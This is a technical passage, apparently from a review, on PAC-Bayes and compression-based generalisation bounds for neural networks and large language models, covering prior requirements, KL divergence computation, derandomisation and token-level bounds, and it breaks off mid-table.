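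Independence makes a bound valid but not necessarily tight. Picard-Weibel and colleagues worked out what tightness requires of the prior. Their results apply to bounds that depend on the posterior only through its average empirical risk and a convex measure of its divergence from the prior, and that increase with both. These include the McAllester, Maurer and Catoni bounds. The results do not cover bounds that also use the variance of the loss.

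As with the linear form, the best value of any such bound depends only on how empirical risk is distributed under the prior. This is because any posterior's probability can be redistributed among models with the same empirical risk, in proportion to their prior probabilities. Doing so leaves the average risk unchanged and cannot increase the divergence, so the bound is at least as good. The best posterior can therefore weight two models with the same empirical risk in proportion to their prior probabilities, even if one is a simple rule and the other a table of memorised answers, so any preference for the simple rule has to come from the prior.

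A further theorem establishes that moving prior probability from models with high empirical risk to models with low empirical risk never worsens the best bound. Picard-Weibel and colleagues used this to calculate a minimum requirement. To guarantee a risk of at most G with Catoni's linear form, for any α between 0 and 1, the prior must satisfy

P(models with R̂ ≤ G/(1 − α)) ≥ (α/δ) exp(−2nG²)

If G is below √(ln(1/δ)/2n), the linear form cannot provide the guarantee under any prior.

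They illustrate the formula with a guarantee of 1.5% error on MNIST, from 60,000 examples with δ = 0.035. Setting α to about 0.1, they find that the prior must give a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹² to models with a training error below about 1.7%. This is one draw in 190 billion, or a divergence of 26 nats. A numerical calculation gives a stricter requirement, a probability of at least 5.3 × 10⁻¹¹ for models with less than 1% error.

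These probabilities look tiny, but an uninformed prior falls far short of them. Picard-Weibel and colleagues calculate that random guessing would get fewer than 1.65% of the images wrong with a probability below 10⁻⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰. They also consider a much more favourable prior, which already sorts the images perfectly into groups and only assigns the labels at random:

| What the prior already knows | Probability of a sufficiently low error |
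|---|---|
| Ten groups, one for each digit, each with a different label | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Twenty groups, two for each digit | below 2 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| One hundred groups, ten for each digit | below 5 × 10⁻⁹⁶ |

Only the prior with ten groups meets the requirement. Picard-Weibel and colleagues conclude that a tight bound depends on a prior that favours good predictors, which conflicts with the view that the prior is only a device for calculation. They also doubt that ordinary random weights could provide such a prior. In very wide and deep networks with suitably scaled Gaussian weights, the output becomes almost insensitive to the input, so the prior puts nearly all its probability on useless models. Tighter inequalities would relax the exact numerical requirement but would still depend only on the distribution of empirical risk under the prior.

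### Certificates compared with held-out bounds

Learned priors meet the requirement because training has already made their central networks accurate. The prior is learned without S₂, the data used to compute the bound, so an analyst could test the prior's central network on S₂ and get a held-out bound without the PAC-Bayes step. Picard-Weibel and colleagues compared held-out bounds of this kind with 14 PAC-Bayes certificates from two papers by Pérez-Ortiz and various co-authors. The held-out bound was better in 13 cases. The table gives six of the 14, all at a confidence level of 96.5%.

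| Dataset and network | PAC-Bayes certificate | Held-out bound | Test error | Examples in S₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, convolutional | 1.55% | 1.20% | 1.04% | 30,000 |
| MNIST, fully connected | 2.79% | 2.24% | 2.02% | 30,000 |
| CIFAR10, 15 layers, 50% of data in prior | 19.54% | 17.44% | 16.88% | 30,000 |
| CIFAR10, 15 layers, 70% of data in prior | 16.67% | 15.60% | 14.90% | 18,000 |
| Spambase | 14.0% | 9.41% | 7.7% | 1,840 |
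| Electricity | 22.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% | 18,124 |

Electricity is the only exception, by 0.6 percentage points. The two bounds concern different predictors, since the posterior has also learned from S₂. But a tight certificate usually requires a narrow prior, which keeps the posterior almost identical to the prior. Picard-Weibel and colleagues therefore regard these certificates as an overly complex way to obtain a test bound.

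Dziugaite and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They agree that a developer who only wants the tightest guarantee should train on most of the data and keep a small part for testing. But in their view, a held-out bound "simply reports that generalization has occurred". A bound with a learned prior also contains information about the training algorithm, because it is tight only if the early data largely determine the final weights. Their MNIST runs supported this. Networks trained on part of the data ended up with weights close to those of networks trained on all of it, as long as both runs began with the same examples in the same order. This is a finding about stability, but it does not explain why the weights that both runs reach should work on new data.

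The comparison also helps explain why the divergence did not grow with network size in the experiments by Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues. If only the distribution of empirical risk matters, the divergence at the best posterior is effectively between two distributions over a single number, however many weights the network has. Larger networks generalised better after the first stage of training, so their priors already gave more probability to models with low risk. Moving further towards the best models would have reduced the risk only slightly, so the optimum had a smaller divergence. This account assumes that the Gaussian posteriors came close to the ideal ones. For a prior learned from no data, Picard-Weibel and colleagues expect the divergence to grow with size if the extra weights make a typical model worse.

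The same reasoning applies to comparisons between base models. If a large base model has a smaller divergence after fine-tuning than a small one, the large model may have been better at the task beforehand. The smaller divergence would not then mean that it had less capacity to fit the data.

### Whether a good base model explains generalisation

Song, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sparse is Enough in Fine-tuning Pre-trained Large Language Models* that pre-training improves the prior by lowering the probability of weights that cannot represent language, which brings the prior closer to the posterior and tightens the bound. As evidence, they compare the loss and its gradients around random and pre-trained weights. In one layer of RoBERTa-Large, a language model, 1% of the gradient components accounted for 99% of the gradient's length after pre-training. This suggests that fine-tuning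 can work by changing few weights.

But this is only indirect evidence about the divergence. Song and colleagues also found that the loss varies much more sharply around pre-trained weights than around random ones, and that on some tasks the pre-trained weights started with a higher loss. Sharp variation limits how much noise a posterior can add to the weights without losing accuracy, and a narrower posterior can have a larger divergence. The requirement that Picard-Weibel and colleagues derived is more direct because it concerns the share of models near the base weights that already do well on the new task.

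If that share is large, pre-training explains most of the good generalisation. Picard-Weibel and colleagues regard this as a weakness when the prior and the posterior come from the same dataset. The bound then assumes that training on the first part of the data generalises to the second, which is what it was meant to explain.

The objection has less force for fine-tuning. Someone who asks why a fine-tuned model generalises from 1,000 examples usually takes the base model as given, and the right answer may be that it had already learned most of what it needed in pre-training. The divergence can quantify this answer. Suppose a base model already sorts inputs perfectly into ten classes but does not know which label belongs to which class, and the prior treats all 3.6 million label assignments as equally likely. A posterior that picks the right assignment has a divergence of 15.1 nats from this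 prior. With 1,000 examples, no training errors and δ = 0.05, the kl form guarantees an error of at most 2.2%. Testing models drawn from the prior would only show that they are wrong about 90% of the time, so the PAC-Bayes step adds a great deal here, unlike in most of the published cases.

If a developer kept 300 of the 1,000 examples for testing and the fine-tuned model made no mistakes on them, the guarantee would be even better, at 1.0%. But the guarantee would be the same whether fine-tuning had taught the model only the ten labels or the entire task.

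## Computing the divergence for a network with billions of weights

Fine-tuning returns a single setting of the weights. A distribution that puts all its probability on that setting, called a point mass, has infinite divergence from any continuous prior, because such a prior gives every individual setting zero probability. This is true even if fine-tuning leaves the base weights unchanged. Analysts therefore add random noise to the fine-tuned weights, and the divergence depends on how much noise they choose to add.

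### The Gaussian formula

Let the network have D weights, and let Δ be the displacement. P is a Gaussian centred on the base weights with standard deviation σ_P in every weight, and Q is a Gaussian centred on the adapted weights with standard deviation σ_Q. Then

KL(Q‖P) = ‖Δ‖²/(2σ_P²) + (D/2)[σ_Q²/σ_P² − 1 − ln(σ_Q²/σ_P²)]

The first term, the displacement part, grows with the squared distance that training moved the weights. The second, the variance part, depends only on the number of weights and the two noise levels. If each weight has its own noise level, both parts become sums over the weights.

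Suppose both standard deviations are 0.01 and the displacement has length 1. The variance part is zero and the displacement part is 1/(2 × 0.01²), or 5,000 nats. If both standard deviations are 0.001 instead, the same displacement gives a divergence of 500,000 nats. With 500,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square-root form adds 0.07 to the training error in the first case and 0.71 in the second.

More noise makes the divergence smaller, but the bound also contains R̂(Q), the training error of the noisy network. Pitas (2019), in *Dissecting Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds based on the Mean-Field Approximation*, notes that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in D dimensions, where D is large, concentrates at a distance of about √D × σ from its centre. For 4 billion weights and a standard deviation of 0.01, this distance is about 632, which is hundreds of times longer than the displacement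 in the example. The bound is useful only if the network's training error stays low after a perturbation of that size.

The variance part can be enormous even without displacement. If a network has 4 billion weights and the posterior variance is half the prior's, each weight contributes only 0.097 nats, but the total is about 3.9 × 10⁸ nats. With 500,000 examples, the square-root form adds a penalty of nearly 20 to an error rate that cannot exceed 1. To stay within the 9,990 nats worked out earlier for a complexity term of 0.1, the posterior variance would have to be within about 0.3% of the prior's, and a difference of that size would leave nothing for the displacement.

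The variance part also explains why the divergence becomes infinite as σ_Q approaches zero. Once σ_Q is far below σ_P, each halving of σ_Q adds about one bit per weight, or 500 megabytes for 4 billion weights.

### Optimising the noise

The posterior's noise can differ between directions in weight space. A large network's predictions barely change along many of these directions, so the posterior can keep the prior's full variance there without adding to the variance part of the divergence. Suppose only 5,000 directions are sensitive and the posterior variance in each is a hundredth of the prior's. Each of these directions adds 1.81 nats, so the variance part totals about 9,000 nats, whether the network has 1 million weights or 4 billion.

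Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, searched for such a posterior to obtain their bounds on MNIST. They first trained networks on 55,000 images to separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They then gave each weight its own noise level and used gradient descent to adjust the weights, the noise levels and the prior's variance to minimise a PAC-Bayes bound. Because a count of mistakes has no useful gradient, they used a smooth loss during this search and the error rate in the final bound.

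They centred the prior on the random initial weights. They had to choose its variance from a grid fixed in advance, with steps of about 1%, and this choice added roughly 12 nats to the bound's complexity term. The average training error under Q has no formula, so they estimated it from 150,000 draws of the weights. The bounds hold with probability 96.5%.

| Hidden layers | Weights | Divergence (nats) | Bound on error | Test error with noise | Test error before noise |
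|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 600 units | 471,000 | 5,144 | 0.161 | 0.034 | 0.018 |
| 1 × 1,200 | 943,000 | 5,977 | 0.179 | 0.035 | 0.018 |
| 2 × 300 | 326,000 | 5,791 | 0.170 | 0.034 | 0.015 |
| 2 × 600 | 832,000 | 6,534 | 0.186 | 0.033 | 0.016 |
| 2 × 1,200 | 2,384,000 | 8,558 | 0.223 | 0.035 | 0.015 |
| 3 × 600 | 1,193,000 | 7,861 | 0.201 | 0.032 | 0.013 |
| 1 × 600, random labels | 472,000 | 201,131 | 1.352 | 0.503 | 0.508 |

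With true labels, the divergence is a small fraction of a nat per weight. It also separates learning from memorisation here, since the divergence of the network trained on random labels is 39 times that of the same architecture trained on true labels. But among the six networks that learned the task, the divergence varies by a factor of 1.7 while the test errors are almost the same.

The figure for random labels is also far from the best possible. If Q had equalled P, the divergence would have been zero, the training error about 0.5 and the bound only slightly higher. Dziugaite and Roy acknowledge that the search should ideally have moved towards Q = P, but it stopped at a training error of 0.112 and a vacuous bound. A computed divergence therefore depends partly on how well the optimiser worked.

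Pitas tested which parts of this method mattered, using networks with two hidden layers of 300 units on MNIST. Moving the centre of the prior from zero to the initial weights was enough to make the bounds non-vacuous, even with the same noise level for every weight. Learning a separate noise level for each weight brought little or no further improvement. Pitas kept the centre of the posterior fixed because the tests would otherwise have measured the surroundings of a different network. The same precaution applies to measuring how much capacity a particular fine-tuning run used.

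### The cost of a restricted posterior

A PAC-Bayes theorem holds for every posterior, but a computer can search only a family of posteriors that it can store and sample from. The smallest bound within that family is still valid, but it may be much looser than the smallest bound over all posteriors for the same prior and data. For Catoni's linear form, the bound for a posterior Q exceeds that overall minimum by exactly KL(Q‖G)/λ, where G is the Gibbs posterior.

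This applies to the whole bound, not to the divergence alone. A restricted search may return a posterior with a smaller divergence but a higher training error, so a low divergence from such a search does not mean the adaptation was simple.

The most common restriction is independent Gaussian noise in each weight, called a factorised or mean-field posterior. It needs only two numbers per weight, a centre and a noise level, but it can make the divergence much larger than necessary. Suppose 1,000 weights affect the predictions only through their sum, and the variance of that sum must be a hundredth of its value under the prior. A posterior with correlated noise can narrow that one direction and leave the other 999 unchanged, which adds 1.8 nats. With independent noise, the distributions of all 1,000 weights must become narrower, which adds about 1,800 nats for the same predictions.

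#### Curvature

One way to find the sensitive directions is to measure the curvature of the training loss. Near a trained network the loss is roughly quadratic, so noise of variance σ² in a direction with curvature h raises it by about hσ²/2. Pitas derived the noise that minimises λ times this rise plus the divergence:

1/σ_Q² = 1/σ_P² + λh

In a flat direction h is zero and the posterior keeps the prior's variance. The larger the curvature, the narrower the posterior.

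With independent noise, this formula improved the MNIST bounds by 5–10% over noise found by gradient descent, so part of the earlier failure came from the optimiser. Pitas then also fitted the prior's variances to the training data, which makes the bound invalid but shows what an ideal choice could achieve. The MNIST bounds improved by another 5–10% but were still far from tight, and every CIFAR10 bound remained vacuous.

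Correlated noise requires the full table of curvatures between pairs of weights. For 4 billion weights, this table has 1.6 × 10¹⁹ entries, so analysts have to approximate it. Pitas used a simplified form of K-FAC, a method that divides the table into small blocks, and allowed correlations only between weights that feed the same neuron. At moderate to low training error, the resulting bounds were 4.4–8.2% better than the invalid bounds with independent noise. Each experiment took 25 to 33 hours, even though these networks were thousands of times smaller than a modern language model.

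The quadratic approximation affects how good the chosen posterior is, but it does not invalidate the bound, because the theorem uses that posterior's exact divergence and measured training error.

#### Low-rank coordinates

LoRA allows a much larger reduction. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, halving the variance of every weight adds about 1.6 million nats to the divergence, while halving it for only the 65,536 numbers of a rank-8 correction adds about 6,300. The divergence is still too large for many models. Halving the variance of the 17.5 million trainable numbers in the GPT-3 example would add 1.7 million nats, giving a penalty of 1.3 with 500,000 examples.

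The prior has to use the same coordinates as the posterior. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks*, study networks whose weight matrices are products of two thin matrices with random entries. They prove that all such products lie in a set with zero volume in the full weight space. A Gaussian prior over the full matrix gives this set zero probability, so the divergence is infinite again despite the noise. They avoid this by placing both distributions on the thin matrices, and derive a complexity term that grows with √(r(m + n)) instead of √(mn) for an m × n matrix of rank r. In the rank-8 example, √(r(m + n)) is 16 times smaller than √(mn).

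Changing the coordinates in this way changes both the prior and the posterior, so the new bound can be lower than the one for full weights, but it covers only low-rank models. Toure and Stephens show that replacing a trained matrix with its best rank-r approximation increases the loss by at most an amount that depends on the discarded singular values, which measure the strength of the missing components. The approximation works well if these values are small. Different pairs of thin matrices can have the same product, so a divergence between distributions over the pairs can include differences that don't affect predictions.

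### Training on the bound

Dziugaite and Roy minimised a bound after ordinary training. PAC-Bayes training instead uses a bound as the objective from the start, so the weights and the noise are learned together. Minimising the training error alone would shrink the noise towards zero. The complexity term counteracts this because it falls as the noise gets closer to the prior's.

*PAC-tuning* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2023) applies the idea to fine-tuning pre-trained language models on very small training sets. It centres the prior on the pre-trained weights and uses separate noise levels for these weights and for the new, untrained output layer. The first stage of training minimises a PAC-Bayes bound. The second keeps the learned noise levels but drops the complexity term, because the model usually cannot fit the data well with that term. The method outperformed strong baselines on five tasks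 from GLUE, a benchmark of English language understanding.

These results support the use of learned noise in fine-tuning but provide little evidence about the divergence as a measure of capacity. The final weights come from the second stage, which places no limit on the divergence, so the bound minimised in the first stage does not certify them. An analyst could compute a new bound for the final model, but it might well be vacuous.

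PAC-tuning takes its bound from *Improving Generalization of Complex Models under Unbounded Loss Using PAC-Bayes Bounds* (Zhang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2023). Language models and classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which has no upper limit, but most PAC-Bayes training methods require a bounded loss. Two earlier bounds for unbounded losses were of little use as training objectives. For a convolutional network on CIFAR10, they had values of 5.17 and 5.08 and barely fell during training, although the untrained network's test loss was only 2.30.

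The new method learns the variances of the prior and the posterior from the same data, which its theorem allows. It roughly matches the test accuracy of ordinary training with carefully tuned regularisation, and needs less tuning. This accuracy doesn't show that the bound is tight, because an objective can guide training well even if its value is far above the true loss. The method also has to estimate one constant in the bound from the training data, which makes the bound's numerical value less reliable as a guarantee.

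### The certified predictor and the deployed network

Developers normally deploy one fixed network, not the randomised predictor that a bound on R(Q) covers. For this reason, Leblanc and Germain consider standard PAC-Bayes bounds unusable in many practical situations (*A Framework for PAC-Bayes Derandomization*, 2025). Drawing fresh noise for each prediction would also take a lot of computation for a language model with billions of weights.

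The network at the centre of Q may well perform better than the noisy ones, as it did in Dziugaite and Roy's experiments, but the basic theorem does not guarantee this. If the loss were a convex function of the weights, the central network's loss could never exceed the average over Q, but a neural network's loss is not convex.

Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, give the exact cost of moving from Q to its centre w̄:

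penalty = [R(w̄) − R(Q)] − [R̂(w̄) − R̂(Q)]

The penalty is the extra error that noise causes on the training data minus the extra error it causes on new data. For Dziugaite and Roy's first network, noise raised the training error from 0.001 to 0.028 and the test error from 0.018 to 0.034, so the penalty was about 0.011, ignoring the small shift in the weights during the search. It is difficult to guarantee a small penalty without test data. Lemire Paquin and colleagues do so for smooth losses, using measures of how sharply the network's outputs respond to changes in its weights. Their additional terms approach zero as the sample grows.

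An older method uses the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes the two inequalities it needs. First, the error of the fixed network must be no greater than the share of noisy predictions with a margin below γ/2. Second, that share must be no greater than the share of the fixed network's own predictions with a margin below γ. An ordinary PAC-Bayes bound on the noisy predictions then also covers the fixed network. In one version, the noise may not change any output by more than γ/4 on any input. The noise must often be very small to meet this condition, and when both distributions have the same variance, reducing the noise tenfold multiplies the displacement part of the divergence by 100.

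*FragileFlow* uses a related condition for fine-tuned models that choose among a few options. The condition is that, with probability at least 1 − ρ, the noise changes no option's score by more than γ/2 on any possible input. If it holds, the deployed network's error rate on its worst class is at most ρ plus a multiple of the probability that noisy models give to wrong options when the right one does not lead by a safe margin. PAC-Bayes bounds this probability. For the gate function used in the paper, the multiple is 2(1 + e^γ), which is at least 4. Because the condition covers all possible inputs, a finite test set cannot establish it, and the training method encourages it but does not guarantee it.

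Disintegrated bounds, such as Alquier's version of the linear form for a single draw from Q, hold with high probability over both the sample and the draw. *A General Framework for the Practical Disintegration of PAC-Bayesian Bounds* (2021) derives such bounds for any type of classifier, in a form suitable for training, and reports almost no loss in the guarantee. In the Gaussian example, with a displacement of length 1 and a noise of 0.01, the logarithm that replaces the divergence averages 5,000 nats with a standard deviation of only 100, which suggests why the loss can be small. But the guarantee applies to the noisy draw, so it still does not cover a developer who deploys the original fine-tuned weights.

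Another option is to deploy a majority vote over networks drawn from Q. The vote can be wrong only when at least half of the networks are wrong, so its error rate is at most twice R(Q). Leblanc and Germain's framework converts PAC-Bayes bounds into guarantees for single predictors, including majority votes. Its bounds were up to twice as good as those of popular alternatives, though the predictors were sometimes less accurate. Voting among many copies of a large language model would take even more compute than drawing fresh noise for each prediction.

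Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, avoid noise altogether by rounding the trained weights to a finite set of values. A point mass on the rounded weights has a finite divergence, as in the Occam bound, and the guarantee applies directly to the deployed network. Lamb and colleagues accept that an optimised noisy posterior might give a tighter bound, but it would require repeated sampling and evaluation. Rounding alone does not make the divergence small. Their bounds for standard LoRA were all vacuous, and they, like Zhu and colleagues, replace LoRA with a much smaller parameterisation, which can have as few as one trainable number.

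## Description length in place of the divergence: bounds for pre-trained language models

Rounding the weights makes the divergence finite, but its size still depends on how much probability the prior gives to the rounded network. A general choice is to use a prior that favours networks with short descriptions, so that the complexity term depends on the size of a compressed file. Researchers have used such priors to obtain bounds for language models with up to 70 billion weights.

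### A prior that favours short programs

Fix a programming language, and let K(h) be the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs the model h. This length is the model's Kolmogorov complexity. Assume also that no complete program is the beginning of another, so a computer can tell where each one ends. The short-program prior, which derives from Ray Solomonoff's work in 1964, is

P(h) = 2^(−K(h)) / Z

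where Z is the sum of 2^(−K(h)) over all models. For programs of this kind Z is at most 1, so ln(1/P(h)) is at most K(h) ln 2.

No algorithm can compute K(h) in general. But the bound needs only an upper limit on K(h), and any program that outputs the model provides one. If a compressed file of l bits reproduces the model, and Q puts all its probability on that model, then

KL(Q‖P) ≤ l ln 2 + 2 ln l

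The second term accounts for marking where the file ends. For a file of one kilobyte (8,192 bits), the two terms are 5,678 and 18 nats. The bound is still valid with a poor compressor, but it is looser.

The decompression program, the architecture and the seed for the random initial weights add nothing to the file if the analyst fixes them in advance, but any choice that depends on the sample makes the file longer. For example, keeping the best of eight learning rates adds three bits.

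This prior gives individual models positive probability, so Q needs no noise and the Occam bound applies directly to the network stored in the file. If the loss has range Δ instead of 1, the complexity term is multiplied by Δ.

### Compressed image classifiers

Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, obtained bounds with compression methods that engineers already used to fit networks onto small devices. For MNIST, they kept 1.5% of the 431,000 weights of a small convolutional network and rounded them to 16 shared values, which reduced the network to 8.1 kilobytes. They then added a little noise to the remaining weights, which saved 1.9 kilobytes by the bits-back argument, and reached an error bound of 46%. The noise is optional, but adding it makes the predictor randomised again.

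Their ImageNet network had an effective size of 350 kilobytes and an error bound of 96.5%. This bound is non-vacuous because random guessing among 1,000 categories is wrong 99.9% of the time, and it was the first such bound for a realistic network on ImageNet. SqueezeNet, which others had already compressed to about half a megabyte, had a bound of 98.6% without any noise.

Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization*, made the files much smaller by restricting training itself. They wrote the D weights of a network as

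θ = θ₀ + Pw

where θ₀ is the random starting point, w is a list of d trainable numbers, and P is in this formula a fixed random matrix, not the prior. A seed generates θ₀ and P, so the file has to contain only w. They rounded w to a few learned values and gave the commonest values the shortest codes. A larger d fits the data better but needs a larger file, so they tried several values and paid for the choice in bits.

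| Dataset | Compressed size | Bound on error | Best bound by earlier methods | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.4 KB | 11.6% | 21.7% | 90% |
| CIFAR10 | 1.2 KB | 58.2% | 89.9% | 90% |
| CIFAR100 | 4.1 KB | 94.6% | 100% | 99% |
| ImageNet | 46.3 KB | 93.5% | 96.5% | 99.9% |

(The paper's text gives 94.1% for ImageNet.) When Lotfi and colleagues pruned the CIFAR10 network instead of training it in a subspace, the file grew to 57.8 kilobytes and the bound became vacuous. The compressed size therefore depends heavily on the compression method, and they doubt that theirs is close to the theoretical limit.

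All the bounds in the table measure the network relative to a random initialization. With a prior learned from part of the data, the CIFAR10 bound fell to 16.6%, but Lotfi and colleagues consider the looser bounds more informative because they cover everything the network learned.

Compressed size also separates learning from memorisation. Fewer than 2^(k+1) programs have at most k bits, so only a tiny fraction of random labellings have a description much shorter than the labels themselves. Given the images, a network that reproduces the labels is a description of them. Ten equally likely classes carry log₂ 10, or 3.3, bits per label, so a network that has memorised 50,000 random CIFAR10 labels almost certainly needs about 20 kilobytes, compared with 1.2 kilobytes for the network in the table.

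The resulting bound is useless at every sample size. Memorising n such labels takes about n ln 10 nats, so the complexity term in the square-root form is at least √(ln 10/2), or about 1.07. In the kl form, the upper limit on the error rate of a network with no training errors is at least 90%, which is the error rate of random guessing.

Experiments support this argument. When Zhou and colleagues trained 56-layer networks on CIFAR10 with increasing shares of random labels, they could remove half the weights from each with almost no loss of training accuracy. When they removed more, accuracy fell faster for the networks with more random labels. Lotfi and colleagues compared a convolutional network with a fully connected one, each with 500,000 weights. The convolutional network had the better bound on normal images, but lost this advantage when they shuffled the pixels, which destroyed the local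 patterns that convolutions exploit.

Their bounds still favoured small networks over large ones, although large networks usually generalise better in practice.

### Documents as examples

Language models add three difficulties. The tokens in a text depend on one another, the usual loss has no upper limit, and the models are far larger. Lotfi and colleagues dealt with all three in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*.

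In these bounds, each document is one example, because a developer can sample documents independently even though the tokens inside them are dependent. The loss on a document is its average loss in bits per token.

To limit the loss, they used prediction smoothing, which mixes the model's prediction with a uniform guess over the V tokens in the vocabulary:

smoothed probability = (1 − α) × model's probability + α/V

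The loss on any token is then at most log₂(V/α). With 50,000 tokens and α = 0.1, this limit is 18.9 bits and the range Δ is 18.8 bits. Smoothing raises the loss on any token by at most 0.15 bits, since the smoothed probability is at least 0.9 times the original. A larger α narrows the range but makes good predictions worse. The analyst can choose α after training because it counts as part of the model, and encoding it adds a few bits to the model's description.

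For compression, they combined LoRA with the random subspace in a method called SubLoRA:

θ = θ₀ + LoRA(Pw)

The list w determines the thin LoRA matrices. With 50,000 trainable numbers and 11 possible values for each, it takes at most about 22 kilobytes to store. Unlike ordinary LoRA, SubLoRA trains the model from a random start.

Measuring the training loss on all of OpenWebText, a dataset of 9 billion tokens, would have taken three days on eight processors. The bound instead uses the loss on 10,000 randomly chosen documents and adds a second Hoeffding term for the sampling error, which is about 0.23 bits for the range above. The calculation then took 45 minutes on one processor.

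The table gives their results for GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million weights. Random guessing has a loss of 15.62 bits per token.

| Training method | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Loss on held-out text | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|
| SubLoRA | 12.12 | 10.53 | 96.41% |
| LoRA only | 13.09 | 11.21 | 100% |
| Random subspace only | 14.59 | 13.85 | 96.52% |
| Ordinary training | 70.76 | 4.35 | 100% |

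The SubLoRA bound is only 1.6 bits above the SubLoRA model's actual loss, but that loss is 6.2 bits higher than that of a model trained in the ordinary way. Most of the gap between the guarantee and normal performance therefore comes from the compression, not from looseness in the bound. The guarantee is valid, but the model it covers is too damaged to deploy. Its samples in the paper are disconnected strings of articles, pronouns and punctuation.

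Lotfi and colleagues also trained four larger models, with up to 849 million weights, and obtained bounds between 11.95 and 12.10 bits. They conclude that larger models are more compressible and generalise better. But the improvement is at most 0.17 bits, and the error bounds do not improve with size, at 96.41% for the smallest model and 96.51% for the largest. They tuned the larger models less, so better bounds may be possible.

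### Tokens as examples

A text corpus contains far more tokens than documents. Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, found a way to treat each token as a data point in the bound without assuming that tokens are independent.

For each position in the text, take the model's expected loss over all the tokens that might come next, and subtract its loss on the token that did. Given the preceding text, this difference averages zero for a fixed model. A sequence with this property is a martingale difference sequence, and Azuma's inequality limits its average much as Hoeffding's inequality limits an average of independent numbers. Applying it to every model, weighted by the prior, gives

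average expected next-token loss ≤ R̂(h) + Δ√([ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)] / 2m)

where m is the number of tokens. The amount of smoothing can vary from token to token, in which case Δ is the root mean square of the ranges.

With billions of training tokens, a model's description can be much longer without making the bound vacuous. For GPT-2 small, SubLoRA gave a bound of 10.49 bits per token, and a less restrictive method that builds each weight matrix from sparse blocks lowered it to 7.65. The public GPT-2 model, with ordinary training and simple rounding of its weights, had a slightly lower bound and still wrote fluent text.

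For its next bounds, the group used versions of Meta's LLaMA2 models that other researchers had rounded to two bits per weight. It computed these bounds on Amber, a dataset of 1.2 trillion tokens.

| Model | Dataset | Bound on loss (bits per token) | Random guessing | Bound on next-token error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million weights | OpenWebText | 7.61 | 15.62 | 74.8% |
| GPT-2, 355 million | OpenWebText | 8.50 | 15.62 | 79.2% |
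| GPT-2, 774 million | OpenWebText | 10.47 | 15.62 | 89.5% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion | Amber | 4.28 | 14.97 | 47.6% |
| LLaMA2, 13 billion | Amber | 4.52 | 14.97 | 47.9% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion | Amber | 6.14 | 14.97 | 56.2% |

(The paper's main table lists 6.39 bits for the largest model, but the accompanying error figures match those of its chat version in the full results.)

The bounds get worse with model size because the file grows while the dataset stays the same. At two bits per weight and with a loss range of about 18 bits, the complexity term is roughly 1.1 bits for the 7-billion-parameter model and 3.6 bits for the 70-billion-parameter model. The larger model fits the text better, but not by enough to offset this increase. Choosing a model by its bound would mean choosing the smallest GPT-2, although the larger ones perform better on other tasks.

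#### What a token-level bound guarantees

The expected loss in this theorem is an average over contexts already in the dataset. If we kept the text before each position in the corpus and drew the next token again from the same source, the theorem would bound the model's average loss on these new tokens. The bound does not cover new documents, which contain new contexts.

The guarantee still requires some generalisation, because many continuations are possible at some positions, such as the start of a sentence, and a model that has memorised one of them does badly when the token is drawn again. But if the context determines the next token, a memorised answer is still correct, so the theorem gives no way to distinguish recall from understanding. Lotfi and colleagues used LLaMA2-7B to estimate how uncertain the next token is and found considerable uncertainty at many positions, even deep into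 a text.

They also estimated the expected next-token loss for four GPT-2 models and found correlations of 97.9% and 99.1% with two measures of performance on other tasks. These correlations support bounding the expected next-token loss, but not using the bounds to predict performance, because the bounds rank the GPT-2 models in the opposite order.

The bounds for GPT-2 give a stronger guarantee than short-range word frequencies can provide. A Markov chain predicts the next token from a table of how often each token followed the last few tokens. The best bound for such a chain was 10.5 bits, using one preceding token. With four, the table became so large that the bound rose to 22.4 bits. GPT-2 had a bound of 7.9 bits with four preceding tokens and 7.6 with its full context.

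For some uses, known contexts are the ones that matter. Biologists, for example, often design antibodies by changing parts of existing ones, so they need good predictions for sequences they already have. A model with 94 million weights, trained on antibody sequences, had a bound of 1.62 bits, compared with 4.86 bits for random guessing.

### Why the bound might improve with scale

The LLaMA2 comparison held the dataset fixed, but developers usually train larger models on more data. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, studied models with one weight for every 20 training tokens, which is roughly the ratio that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of computation.

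They replaced Azuma's inequality, which uses only the possible range of the loss, with a version of Freedman's inequality, which also uses how much the loss varies. Earlier versions of Freedman's inequality required the true variance, which is unknown. Their version compares each token's loss with the expected loss under the model's own predictions at that position, so every term can be calculated from the training data.

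Let N be the number of weights, D the number of tokens and b the number of bits per weight. The complexity per token is

C = (N/D) × b ln 2 + a negligible term for confidence

and the bound, in nats per token, is

loss of compressed model ≤ training loss of original + C ln V + Σ√C + √(2C) + quantisation gap

Here Σ measures the variation in the loss, √(2C) is the amount that prediction smoothing adds to the bound, and the quantisation gap is the increase in training loss caused by rounding the weights. As before, the loss on the left is an average over contexts in the training data.

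Finzi and colleagues give an example with three bits per weight and a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. C is then 3 × 0.693/20, or about 0.10, which they round up to 1/9. They take Σ and the quantisation gap to be about 0.1 each.

| Part of the bound | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| C ln V = 11/9 | 1.22 |
| Σ√C = 0.1/3 | 0.03 |
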